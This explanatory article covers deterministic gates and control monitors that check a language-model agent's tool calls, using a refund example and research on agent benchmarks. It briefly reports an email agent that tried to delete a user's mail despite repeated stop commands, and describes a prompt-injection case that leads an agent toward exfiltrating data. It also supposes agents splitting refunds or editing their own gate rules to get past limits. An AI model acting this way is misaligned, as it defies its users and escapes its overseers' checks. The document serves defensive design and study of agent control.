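# Fixed Rules and Overrides: Who Decides What Becomes of a Language Model's Recommendation

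## What happens between a model's suggestion and a committed action?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. It can write that a customer deserves a refund, but the money moves only when other software acts on what the model wrote. Developers call such software a tool, and they call a model that uses tools over several steps an agent.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools (one of the guide's examples is issuing a refund for a lost order). The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The application runs the tool's code. It then sends the result back to the model, which returns either a final reply for the customer or more tool calls.

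The application runs the code, so a company can put any check it likes between the tool call and its execution. If it adds none, whatever the model writes takes effect.

### One refund from start to finish

Suppose a shop uses a model for customer service. A customer who paid 180 dollars for headphones twelve days ago writes that they arrived broken. The model looks up the order and returns a tool call to refund the 180 dollars. That tool call is a *proposal*, a recommendation that has not yet taken effect. To *commit* the proposal is to let it take effect, in this case by refunding the customer.

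The shop has placed a rule between the model's suggestion and the refund. The rule commits any refund of up to 100 dollars if the purchase is no more than 30 days old, and it sends everything else to a clerk. A check in this position is called a *gate*, and the figures 100 and 30 are its *thresholds*. A gate can commit an action, refuse it or *escalate* it, which means passing the case to a person or another system. This gate never refuses, though the shop could add a line that refuses any refund larger than the price the customer paid. The gate escalates the 180-dollar refund because it is over the 100-dollar threshold.

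The clerk opens the case and finds that the shop already credited the customer 60 dollars for the same fault last week, so she pays 120 dollars instead of 180. Her decision is an *override* because it departs from the recommendation. The escalation was not an override, because it only changed who would decide and left the recommendation unchanged.

Large refunds are a standard case for human approval. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists them, along with order cancellations and payments, among the actions that should go to a person until confidence in the agent has grown. It also suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how the run stops before the tool executes, the application stores the run's state, and the same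 run resumes once somebody has approved or rejected the call.

That pause can last all night, and facts can change in the meantime. If a colleague refunds the same order by phone at nine in the evening, the model's originally sound proposal is wrong by the time the clerk arrives. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, defines the commit boundary as the last point where the system can still withhold an effect, and argues that the system should check authority there, in the same operation that makes the change. Two agent toolkits that Santos-Grueiro examined, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, execute approved calls without rereading the approval or the outside facts. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) turns the requirement into an invariant, under which an agent may prepare a proposal from an old snapshot of the data, but only the service in charge of the data can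 put it into effect, and only while the facts that govern it are still current. Unrelated changes to the database do no harm. For the shop, this means looking up the order again when the clerk clicks "approve".

### What "deterministic" means

The shop's rule is a *deterministic gate*: ordinary code that always returns the same result for the same inputs and calls no model. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write such a gate as a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, with "allow" and "reject" as the possible results. In the same notation the refund gate is

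g(amount, purchase date, today's date) = commit, if amount ≤ 100 and today's date − purchase date ≤ 30 days; otherwise escalate.

The gate would commit a 90-dollar refund on day 30 but send the same request to the clerk on day 31. It is still deterministic, because today's date is one of its inputs. The purchase date should come from the shop's own order records, since a customer may have lied about it in the chat and the model may have used the false date. OpenAI similarly advises programmers, though for a different reason, not to make the model fill in arguments that the code already has. Its example is a refund function for which the application supplies the order number.

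None of this makes the rule correct. If a programmer types 1000 where the policy has 100, the gate will commit the 180-dollar refund every time. Two refunds of 90 dollars on the same order would both pass, unless the rule also counts earlier refunds. Reddy and colleagues wrote gates for a simulated airline help desk. They found that one of them, on baggage allowances, was perfectly repeatable but wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals.

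A deterministic gate also doesn't make the model repeatable. Reddy and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, five times on each of 50 airline tasks, with its temperature set to zero, which should remove the randomness from its choice of words. On average 29.6% of runs succeeded, but only 8% of tasks succeeded all five times. Some of the variation may have come from a second model that played the customer, also at temperature zero. The shop's model might likewise propose 180 dollars for a complaint on Monday and 95 dollars for an identical one on Tuesday. The gate will always escalate the first amount and commit the second, but it doesn't control which amount the model proposes.

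Someone also has to decide what happens when the gate itself fails, for example because the order database is down. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, so that a bug in a gate could not block legitimate work. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI instead recommends not running the action if a review times out or is unavailable. A shop that pays out money has an easier choice, since it can escalate the decision.

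### What a gate is not

The shop could have skipped the code and written in the model's prompt, "Never refund more than 100 dollars without asking a clerk." Models follow such instructions much of the time. But the instruction is only text for the model to process, and nothing in the software stops the payment if the model doesn't follow it.

Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email inbox and told it to suggest deletions but "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software summarises a long conversation to free up space, and the summary dropped the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands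 to stop. Compaction would not have affected a gate on the delete function, because such a gate does not depend on the conversation's contents.

A prompt can also fail while it still contains the instruction. Santos-Grueiro gave five models service tasks with the authorization rule stated in the prompt, then changed the facts behind the authorization during the work. When the models got no signal of the change, all five usually finished the task with an unauthorized effect, even where one of their tools could have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all such effects for three of the models and fewer for the other two. The instruction therefore prevented many unauthorized effects, provided that the model had the relevant fact.

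A filter on the final text screens only the reply to the customer, for example for rude language or private data. In the refund example, the reply ("Your 180 dollars are on the way") comes after the tool has run, so a filter can block the reply but not the payment. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, rather than relying only on checks of an agent's input or output.

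Developers can also ask the model to criticise its own answer before acting on it, a technique called reflection. This may catch slips, but the criticism relies on the same assumptions as the answer, and there is often no error message to reveal a mistake. In the airline simulation, many tools accepted any well-formed call, even if policy forbade it. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

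The closest alternative to a deterministic gate is a second model that acts as judge. It can sit in the same place and return the same kinds of result, so it is also a gate, but not a deterministic one. Anthropic offers both for Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Hooks guide* describes scripts that run before a tool call and can allow it, deny it or ask the user. For decisions that need judgment, a developer can instead send the call to a Claude model, which returns a yes or a no. Such a judge could assess whether the customer's story about the headphones is coherent, which the shop's rule cannot do. But its verdict may change from one run to the next, and a story that fooled the first model may also fool the judge.

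Product descriptions tend to blur this difference. OpenAI uses "guardrail" for blocklists and length limits, which are plain code, and also for an example check on homework questions, which runs a model. A reader therefore can't tell from the word alone whether code or a model makes the decision.

### Who overturns whom

Code overrides the model when the gate refuses a proposed action, such as a 250-dollar refund on a 180-dollar purchase. Whoever wrote the rule made the decision weeks earlier, and nobody reviews the individual case. Designers usually make such refusals hard to undo. In Claude Code, if several hooks return different answers about the same call, a denial takes precedence over a request to ask the user, which takes precedence over an approval.

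If a model recommends paying 180 dollars and a clerk pays 120 instead, she has overridden the model. She can use facts that no one thought to put in a rule, but she can also be tired, rushed or wrong.

One model overrides another when a judge model blocks the call, or when a second model reads the same complaint and recommends 120 dollars, and the application uses that figure. The overriding model does look at the individual case, but it is not accountable as the clerk is, and its decisions are less repeatable than a rule's. Most of the older research on overrides studies people overruling simple scoring formulas, and its results do not automatically apply to overrides by rules or by other models.

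### Four outcomes

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the decision can follow it or depart from it, no matter who does the overriding. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sorts decisions into these four combinations. The names in this table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same scheme.

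| | Recommendation followed | Recommendation overridden |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Correct adherence: the decision is right | Detrimental override: the decision is wrong |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Detrimental adherence: the decision is wrong | Corrective override: the decision is right |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the broader terms over-reliance, for accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, for rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, produces detrimental adherence. When a gate refuses a recommendation it should have allowed, that detrimental override is a *false block*. The share of a gate's refusals that were correct is its *gate precision*.

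The table fits yes-or-no decisions best, since the opposite of a wrong answer is always the right one. It fits amounts less well. If the correct refund is 120 dollars and the clerk changes the recommended 180 dollars to 150, she has overridden a wrong recommendation, but the refund is still wrong.

For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues give two identities, with every term a share of all cases:

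model's accuracy = correct adherence + detrimental overrides

final accuracy = correct adherence + corrective overrides

The reviewer's contribution to accuracy is the share of decisions that are corrective overrides minus the share that are detrimental overrides. Correct adherence cancels out because it counts equally toward the model's accuracy and the accuracy of the final decisions. The total number of overrides is not used in the calculation.

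In a hypothetical example, five clerks each review 100 recommendations to grant or deny a refund, and the model is right in 80 of them.

| Clerk | Overrides | Corrective | Detrimental | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Ben | 20 | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Carla | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Elif | 30 | 15 | 15 | 80 |

Ana, Ben and Carla each override 20% of the model's recommendations. Ana catches every mistake the model makes, while Carla overrides only correct recommendations. Ben chooses blindly, so he overrides right and wrong recommendations in proportion to how common each is, and the shop would do better without his overrides. Elif overrides nearly a third of the recommendations and is exactly as accurate as Dev, who approves everything.

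*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with an even wider spread. If a system is right 66.7% of the time and its users follow it 66.7% of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. Real reviewers fall somewhere between Ana and Carla. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues on used-car prices, about two-thirds of the overrides were of correct advice.

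A shop cannot tell from its override log which kind of clerk it has employed, because the log records when the clerk departed from the model but not which of them was right. Mishra and colleagues had three automotive experts determine the correct answer for every car without seeing the model's advice. The shop would need something similar, such as a careful review of a sample of closed cases. The sample should include refunds that the gate committed by itself. The clerk never sees those, so the override log would not reveal it if the model were often wrong about 60-dollar refunds.

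## What can a fixed rule check, and what can it not?

The shop's gate has so far used two thresholds, 100 dollars and 30 days. A fuller version also counts earlier refunds on the order, and it fits the general form that Reddy and colleagues use:

g(tool name, arguments, state of the database) → {allow, reject}

The gate may read the database but not write to it. With escalation as a further result, the refund rule might look like this:

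```
gate(tool, args, state):
    if tool = "look_up_order":                      return commit
    if tool ≠ "refund":                             return escalate
    if args.amount is not a number above 0:         return refuse
    order = state.orders[args.order_number]
    if order does not exist:                        return refuse
    if order.refunded + args.amount > order.paid:   return refuse
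    if order.refunded + args.amount > 100:          return escalate
    if state.today − order.purchase_date > 30 days: return escalate
    return commit
```

This version treats the broken headphones differently. The customer paid 180 dollars and got 60 back last week, so refunding another 180 would bring the total to 240, and the gate blocks it. If the model then proposes 120, the total is exactly 180 and the case goes to the clerk. This works only if last week's credit is in the field the gate reads. If a colleague entered it as a voucher in another system, the gate counts the earlier credit as zero and sends the full 180 to the clerk.

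Reddy and colleagues call a rule "state-decidable" if code can settle it from the call's arguments and the current state, which do not include the customer's message. Their gates cover only rules of this sort.

### From format checks to risk scores

The simplest rules check format and type. They confirm that an amount is a number rather than the words "one hundred", or that an order number has the right length. These checks catch slips, but a well-formed call can still be bad. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) planted unsafe calls in recorded sequences of tool use, and format checks alone blocked none of them.

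An allowlist permits only the actions on it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) includes a rule that lets a household robot pour water only into listed things, such as houseplants, so the run ends before the robot pours any onto a laptop. A denylist blocks the actions on it and lets everything else through. One of Sigdel and Baral's sample policies blocks shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) that match a few patterns for wiping a disk. There is usually another way to write a destructive command, and whoever writes a denylist has to think of all of them. Gaps in an allowlist block legitimate actions instead, but people complain about this and somebody fixes the list.

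Numeric limits compare an argument with a threshold or with another argument. For example, a rule can require a hotel booking to end after it starts. A limit on each call doesn't restrict the number of calls, so designers add rate limits and budgets. Sigdel and Baral's sample policy permits ten shell commands a minute. If the shop capped automatic refunds at 2,000 dollars a day, a model that offered 90 dollars to everyone who asked could cost the shop at most 2,000 dollars before somebody noticed the next morning.

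Other rules check stored records before allowing an action. In the airline simulation, Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate checks the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. Another gate blocks every change to the number of passengers, because the airline's policy never permits one. Such gates are useful only where the tool doesn't already enforce the rule. If a shop's cancellation tool already returns an error for orders that have shipped, a gate with the same rule adds nothing.

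A rule can also fix the order of steps. One of the airline gates blocks changes to any record that the agent has not read earlier in the session. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) stop a programming agent from uploading code until security scanners have checked every recent edit. A scan that ran before the last edit does not count, so the gate needs an ordered history of events.

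Sometimes no single fact is alarming but several together are. Sigdel and Baral handle this with an additive risk score:

R(call) = w_t · r(tool) + w_a · r(arguments) + w_c · r(context)

Each r is a risk rating, each w is a weight, and the call needs a person's approval when R reaches a threshold τ. Suppose the shop rates the refund tool at 0.6, the amount at dollars divided by 200 (capped at 1), and the context at 1 for a customer account less than a month old and 0 otherwise. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the scores are as follows.

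| Refund | Account | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 dollars | old | 0.18 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.36 | commit |
| 90 dollars | new | 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.66 | approval |
| 180 dollars | old | 0.18 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.54 | approval |
| 5,000 dollars | old | 0.18 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.58 | approval |

If the shop finds this too strict and raises the threshold to 0.6, the 5,000-dollar refund goes through without approval, because an old account offsets any amount. A sum always lets one term offset another in this way, while a hard limit applies regardless of the other factors. A sensible design therefore keeps the 100-dollar rule and uses the score only to send additional cases to the clerk. The score is deterministic as long as ordinary code produces the ratings, but the weights are somebody's opinion, however precisely they are stated.

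### When a gate gives a guarantee

A correct rule guarantees nothing if the payment can bypass it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the basic conditions for preventing this in a similar problem. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and it had to assume that some legitimate user would run hostile programs. The study described a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what that user may do. The monitor must meet three requirements: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

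Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time that suspended its memory checks whenever it acted on a user's behalf. Any checking then depended on the operating system's own code, which ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) called the second requirement *complete mediation*, a name still used today. It means that the system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The paper also argued for small mechanisms because ordinary use does not reveal a hole in a protection system. Customers who get their refunds properly never try the improper route, so only inspection will find it.

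In the shop, complete mediation means listing every way money can leave. Besides the refund tool, the model may have a tool that issues store credit, one that changes the price on an old order, and perhaps a general database tool that can do either. A gate on the refund tool covers none of these other tools. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in FORGE, their enforcement system. It covers tool calls and the common libraries for web requests, but not agent code that opens a raw network connection. In one of their tests, the few attacks that still succeeded went through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check in that setup.

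If a programming agent can edit the folder that holds the gate's rules, it can raise its own limits, either because an attacker told it to or because a limit blocked its task. The shop should therefore store the 100-dollar threshold where none of the model's tools can access it. FORGE's guarantee likewise excludes any policy that permits changes to itself.

The facts can also change between the check and the commit, as the colleague's refund by phone showed. Security researchers call this problem *time of check to time of use*, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in agents. Browser agents are vulnerable because a web page can change after the agent has planned its click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work that exploited this in ten open-source browser agents.

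The same problem can occur with refunds even without an attacker. Suppose two runs of the model handle two emails from the same customer and each proposes a 90 dollar refund at the same moment. Both gates find no earlier refund, so both commit. Looking up the order again just before payment shortens the interval in which this can happen but does not eliminate it. Only a check inside the payment operation, as Santos-Grueiro recommends, ensures that the second gate reads the first refund.

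Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action the policy denies will ever run, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives accurate facts. The monitor also waits to decide until its record includes every event that led to the action. The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the policy.

### Why "never pay twice" is enforceable

Even when all of these conditions are met, a fixed rule cannot enforce some requirements. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider concluded that a monitor that watches a program step by step, and can only stop it before a forbidden step, can enforce only *safety properties*, which are requirements that some bad thing never happens.

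The argument rests on the fact that such a monitor can use information only about the run so far, not about later steps or other possible runs. Here σ is a run, σ[..i] is its first i steps, and P(σ) means "the run σ is acceptable". A policy that the monitor can enforce must then meet three conditions.

- It judges every run by itself, without comparing runs.
- If a finite beginning τ is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it: not P(τ) implies not P(τσ) for all σ. The program might end at any step, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope of a later remedy.
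- If a run is unacceptable, some finite beginning of it already is: not P(σ) implies that there is an i with not P(σ[..i]). Otherwise there would be no moment at which to step in.

The rule "Never pay the same claim twice" meets all three conditions. The bad thing is a second payment, it happens at a definite step, and nothing afterwards changes the fact that it happened. The gate keeps a list of paid claims and blocks any payment for a claim on the list.

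"Every valid claim is eventually paid" fails the last condition. Suppose a customer files a valid claim on 1 March and has not been paid by 20 March. The requirement is not yet broken, because the payment could come on the 21st, and the same is true on every later day. The gate therefore has no step at which it could intervene, and stopping the model would only ensure that the customer stays unpaid. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing.

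A deadline makes "every valid claim is paid within 14 days" a safety property, because any violation is final on day 15. A monitor that can only stop the program still cannot enforce it, since time passes even when the program is stopped. Schneider notes that such a monitor can enforce the limit if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds. The monitor can then halt the program before it reaches the limit, so the policy formally holds even though the customer is no closer to being paid.

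A fixed rule also cannot check requirements that compare one run of the model with another. Suppose the shop does not want refunds to depend on where a customer lives. No single refund can show whether they do, because that depends on what the model would have proposed for the same complaint from another postcode. Schneider classes such requirements as information flow, and observes that monitors said to enforce them actually enforce something stricter. The shop could withhold addresses from the model, but then the model could no longer notice that a parcel went to the wrong town. Any stricter substitute risks losing useful behaviour in this way, and a rule that forbade every action would meet the requirement but make the model useless.

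All of this still holds if the monitor refuses one call and lets the model try something else, as a gate usually does, instead of ending the whole run. Schneider shows that giving monitors this option does not increase the range of policies they can enforce. He also shows that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies at once. A shop can therefore write ten small rules instead of one large one and test each separately.

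### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), also let the monitor suppress an action without stopping the program and insert actions of its own. The monitor can then hold back a series of actions, let the program continue as though they had happened, and release them all once the series is complete and acceptable, as databases have long done with transactions.

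Suppose the shop's accounts require a ledger entry for every refund, and the model usually proposes the refund first. Once the refund is issued, the run violates the rule until the entry is made. A monitor that can only stop the run must either refuse the refund or risk leaving the books wrong. A monitor that can suppress actions holds the refund until the model proposes the entry, then commits both.

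Ligatti and colleagues prove that such monitors can enforce every reasonable *renewal property*. A property is reasonable, in their sense, if a computer can decide whether any finite run is acceptable and if doing nothing is acceptable. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it is acceptable at infinitely many points. It may lapse in between, as the shop's books do between refund and entry, as long as it keeps recovering. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some requirements that something eventually happen, such as the requirement that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

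"Every valid claim is eventually paid" is still not a renewal property in a busy shop, because claims overlap. Even if each customer is paid within the week, some claim may always be open. Ligatti and colleagues discuss a rule of the same form, that a program must eventually close whatever it opens. This is a renewal property with one resource but not with two, since the program can always open one before closing the other and never reach a point at which everything is closed.

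The shop can, however, insert payments with a nightly program that pays every approved claim still open after ten days. This enforces a deadline, which is stricter and more useful than requiring payment "eventually". But ordinary code then has to decide which claims are valid, and the shop brought in a model largely because such code was hard to write.

Holding actions back has practical limits too. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email and report it as sent if the program needs the reply to continue. It also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. In customer service, a monitor can prevent an agent from issuing a refund but can only observe an angry message from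 the customer.

### Failing open and failing closed

A gate may return no verdict because it has crashed or none of its rules covers the case. It *fails open* if the action then goes ahead and *fails closed* if the action is blocked.

The airline gates fail open, meaning that they allow the action if they crash. This is reasonable in a simulation but risky when real money is at stake. If an order number containing a stray symbol crashed the lookup in the pseudocode, the refund would be paid, and anyone who discovered this could repeat it. A gate that fails closed blocks the action instead, so one bug can hold up every refund on a busy Saturday. Escalation reduces the delay only while the clerk can keep up. The choice can differ from tool to tool, because an unchecked order lookup does little harm but an unchecked bank transfer may be impossible to recover.

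For cases that no rule covers, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend *fail-safe defaults*, which deny access unless there is a reason to grant it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse somebody, who then complains, whereas a faulty rule for denying access tends to let things through. The second kind of mistake goes unnoticed because nobody reports, for example, a refund they should not have received.

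FORGE blocks an action if any rule denies it, and otherwise runs it if some rule allows it. If no rule does either, a default applies, which Palumbo and colleagues leave to whoever deploys the system. FORGE also treats any fact missing from its records as false, so the effect of a missing record depends on how the rule is written. "Deny the payment if there is no approval" blocks the payment when the approval record is missing, but "Deny the payment if the account is flagged for fraud" does not block it when the fraud record is missing. One of their airline rules blocks certain cancellations if the agent has retrieved the reservation and the reservation does not qualify. If the agent never retrieved it, that rule does not apply, and only another rule or the default can block the cancellation.

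### How current systems write rules

A shop could write all its gates in an ordinary programming language, as Reddy and colleagues did with short Python functions. Policy languages separate the rules from the rest of the software, so people who don't maintain the software can read and change them.

Wang and colleagues' language, AgentSpec, gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a consequence. Their introductory example concerns a user who asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the consequence is that the user must confirm. The shop's limit would have the same shape:

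```
rule @large_refund
trigger Refund
check refund_total_over_100
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The condition `refund_total_over_100` is a small function that a programmer has to supply. AgentSpec can evaluate its rules before an action, after a result comes back, or when the agent finishes its task. A rule can then stop the run, ask the user, carry out a prepared action, or have the language model examine its own plan and correct it. Only stopping the run and carrying out a prepared action are fixed in advance. If the model examines its own plan, the result is unpredictable even though the rule's trigger is deterministic.

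FORGE uses Datalog, a logic language from database research. A Datalog rule puts the conclusion first and then the conditions, all of which must hold:

```
Deny(a)  :- Refund(a), AlreadyPaid(a).
Allow(a) :- Refund(a), TotalAtMost100(a), Within30Days(a).
```

The first line denies action *a* if it is a refund and the claim has already been paid. Palumbo and colleagues chose Datalog partly because its evaluation always finishes and gives one result for a given set of facts. Programmers can also analyse the rules before using them, for example to find an allow rule and a deny rule that contradict each other.

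The larger difference between the two systems is what their rules can refer to. FORGE records which messages and results may have influenced each action, and its rules can follow these links back over any number of steps. Older policy engines such as Amazon's Cedar and Open Policy Agent decide mainly from who is asking and what they are asking for. In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, an agent reads a supplier's document containing hidden instructions, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email an outside address. Each step is allowed on its own, but the rule blocks the email because both the untrusted document and the confidential file may have influenced it.

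Such tracing is cautious, since FORGE treats anything the model writes as possibly dependent on everything in the conversation so far. In customer service, every proposal depends on something a customer wrote, so a rule against all actions influenced by untrusted text would block every refund. Palumbo and colleagues therefore also tested a finer policy, which checks whether the user asked for the effect and where its target came from. Agents completed nearly twice as many legitimate tasks under this policy as under a blanket rule on untrusted text. The shop could similarly require that the bank account for a refund come from the original payment, never from the chat.

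Sigdel and Baral's language is plainer, with lines for "allow if", "deny if", "require approval if" and a budget. It adds a fourth possible result, *transform*, which changes a call or its output, such as by blacking out a password. This works like a simple version of the editing monitors that Ligatti and colleagues analysed. Sigdel and Baral's system also returns a hint with each refusal on how to fix the call. Hints help an agent recover when it isn't trying to evade the rule, but a model can also learn from a message that names the 100-dollar limit which amount would pass. If the gate did not add up earlier refunds, the model could then split a larger refund into two that are each within the limit.

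Language models can also draft the rules. Palumbo and colleagues used one to translate written policies into Datalog, and they warn that it may drop a clause or invent one. They therefore check that the rules cover every written requirement and add nothing else. Once people have checked the translation and frozen the rules, the model is no longer involved, and the gate is as deterministic as any other. This doesn't hold if a rule calls a model each time it runs, which FORGE permits through external functions.

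### Rules that need interpretation

Many policies contain words that don't correspond to any database field. A shop's terms may promise refunds for faults reported "within a reasonable time", and may let staff make exceptions for customers who acted "in good faith". A clerk who reads the messages can apply these words, but someone must replace them with something code can compute before putting them into a gate.

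A programmer might translate "a reasonable time" as 30 days. The gate then escalates the claim of a customer who was in hospital and wrote on day 31, but commits the claim of a customer who noticed the fault on the first day and used the headphones for four weeks anyway. "Good faith" might become "fewer than three refunds in the past year", which counts against someone who happened to buy three faulty products and clears a first-time fraudster. In both cases the gate works as programmed, but the number and the word cover different sets of cases. Changing the number reduces one kind of error and increases the other. People who know the number can also stay just inside it, which is harder to do with "reasonable".

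The substitution is easy to overlook when the proxy sounds sensible. Wang and colleagues' rule for the transfer to Bob is meant to prevent money from going to the wrong Bob, but it only checks whether the recipient is family, so it can't catch the mistake if the family has two Bobs. One of their rules for a programming agent made the opposite error. It flagged 24 programs for *unsafe deserialization*, a way of loading stored data that can run hidden code. The rule detected the technique but not whether a program used it dangerously, and inspection showed that all 24 programs were harmless because the data in them was fixed and safe.

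Schneider found the same difficulty with words that look far more exact than "good faith". A rule against sending messages after reading a file is correct only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending, even those deep in the system. He advises testing the formal rule on particular scenarios and looking for results that conflict with the informal requirement. For the shop, this would mean running the gate on a few hundred old claims that clerks have already decided and reading those where the gate's result differs from the clerk's decision.

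A fixed time limit is still useful because customers can plan around 30 days, every clerk applies it the same way, and nobody has to argue about it. Time limits work best at the ends of the range, where hardly anyone would dispute the answer. The gate could commit small refunds for faults reported within two weeks, refuse claims made after five years, and send the rest to a person. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary uses the term *prescript* for a rule that exists to bring in human judgment before access is granted. The shop's two cutoffs determine how much the clerk has to read, and if she still gets nine claims out of ten, the gate has saved her very little work.

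## Do fixed gates make language-model agents more reliable?

Blocking a wrong refund saves the shop money, but the customer still needs the right one, so several experiments in 2026 measured whether agents complete more tasks correctly when gates check their calls. Most use τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that covers a shop, a telephone company and the airline help desk. The agent has the company's written policy in its prompt, and the benchmark scores each run mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one.

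### Errors that raise no alarm

Many of the airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, so a forbidden cancellation goes through without an error message. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent policy violation. Rerunning the agent doesn't solve the problem, because the company can't tell from the record that the run went wrong. A gate blocks the forbidden call and returns a reason, and the agent can then try something else.

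They ran gpt-4o-mini on all 50 airline tasks, five times each, with and without their four gates. The gates had no access to the benchmark's correct answers. Without gates, 74 of 250 runs succeeded (29.6%), and with them 105 did (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). In a second comparison, with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, success rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

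An average doesn't show how often the agent gets the same task right every time, which matters to a company that handles the same request every day. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that k separate runs of a task all succeed. If c of a task's n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. A task that succeeded in three of five runs scores 3/5 for k = 1, 3/10 for k = 2 and zero for k = 4. Averaged over the 50 tasks, the results were as follows.

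| Runs that must all succeed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

The relative gap widens from left to right. The agent succeeded on all five attempts at more than three times as many tasks with gates as without them. Even with gates, it failed at least once on about three-quarters of the tasks, so no airline would let it serve customers.

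Reddy and colleagues also tried the gates on a stronger model, gpt-5.2, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They didn't replicate this test, and the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points, so the gain could be close to zero. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs, which suggests that this model also proposed forbidden changes. On three tasks where the gates blocked something, the model did worse with them than without them.

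### Which gates did the work

A gate can change a run only by refusing a call. With gpt-4o-mini, the gates refused at least one call on 26 of the 50 tasks, and the success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, where the gates refused nothing, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%. That second increase must be variation between runs, and some of the first may be too. But 25 of the 31 additional successes came from the tasks where gates refused a call, as one would expect if the gates caused most of the improvement.

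Reddy and colleagues then audited each gate separately. They counted a refused call as a false block if the benchmark's reference solution makes the same call. The audit added a fifth gate, on the cheapest fares, to the four in the main test. The last column gives the change in success, in percentage points, when they removed one gate from the five.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Gate precision | Success after removal |
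|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Cheapest fares | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

They credit nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate because it is the only one whose removal lowered success. The last column is weak evidence for this. Removing the passenger gate raised success by four points, although all nine of its refusals were correct, and success on the 24 tasks that no gate touched had changed by five points. One task provides better evidence. In it, the customer lies about the time of booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With gates, the agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs on gpt-4o-mini and the larger gpt-4.1. Without them, it succeeded at most once in 16. The gate took the booking time from the database, so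 the customer's false claim did not affect its decision.

The baggage gate's log would show 42 refusals, each with a policy rule as its reason, so a manager could easily mistake them for 42 prevented violations. The manager couldn't spot the error from the average for the whole set either, because success rose by 12 points even with the bad gate included.

### Where there is nothing to catch

Reddy and colleagues also ran two tests with tools that already enforce the rules. On eight tasks in τ²-bench's shop, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without gates and 37 with them. The difference may be chance, but they trace most of it to a bug that made a gate block corrected attempts the tool would have accepted. The other test used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of multi-step tool use in which bad calls generally produce errors. Their gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

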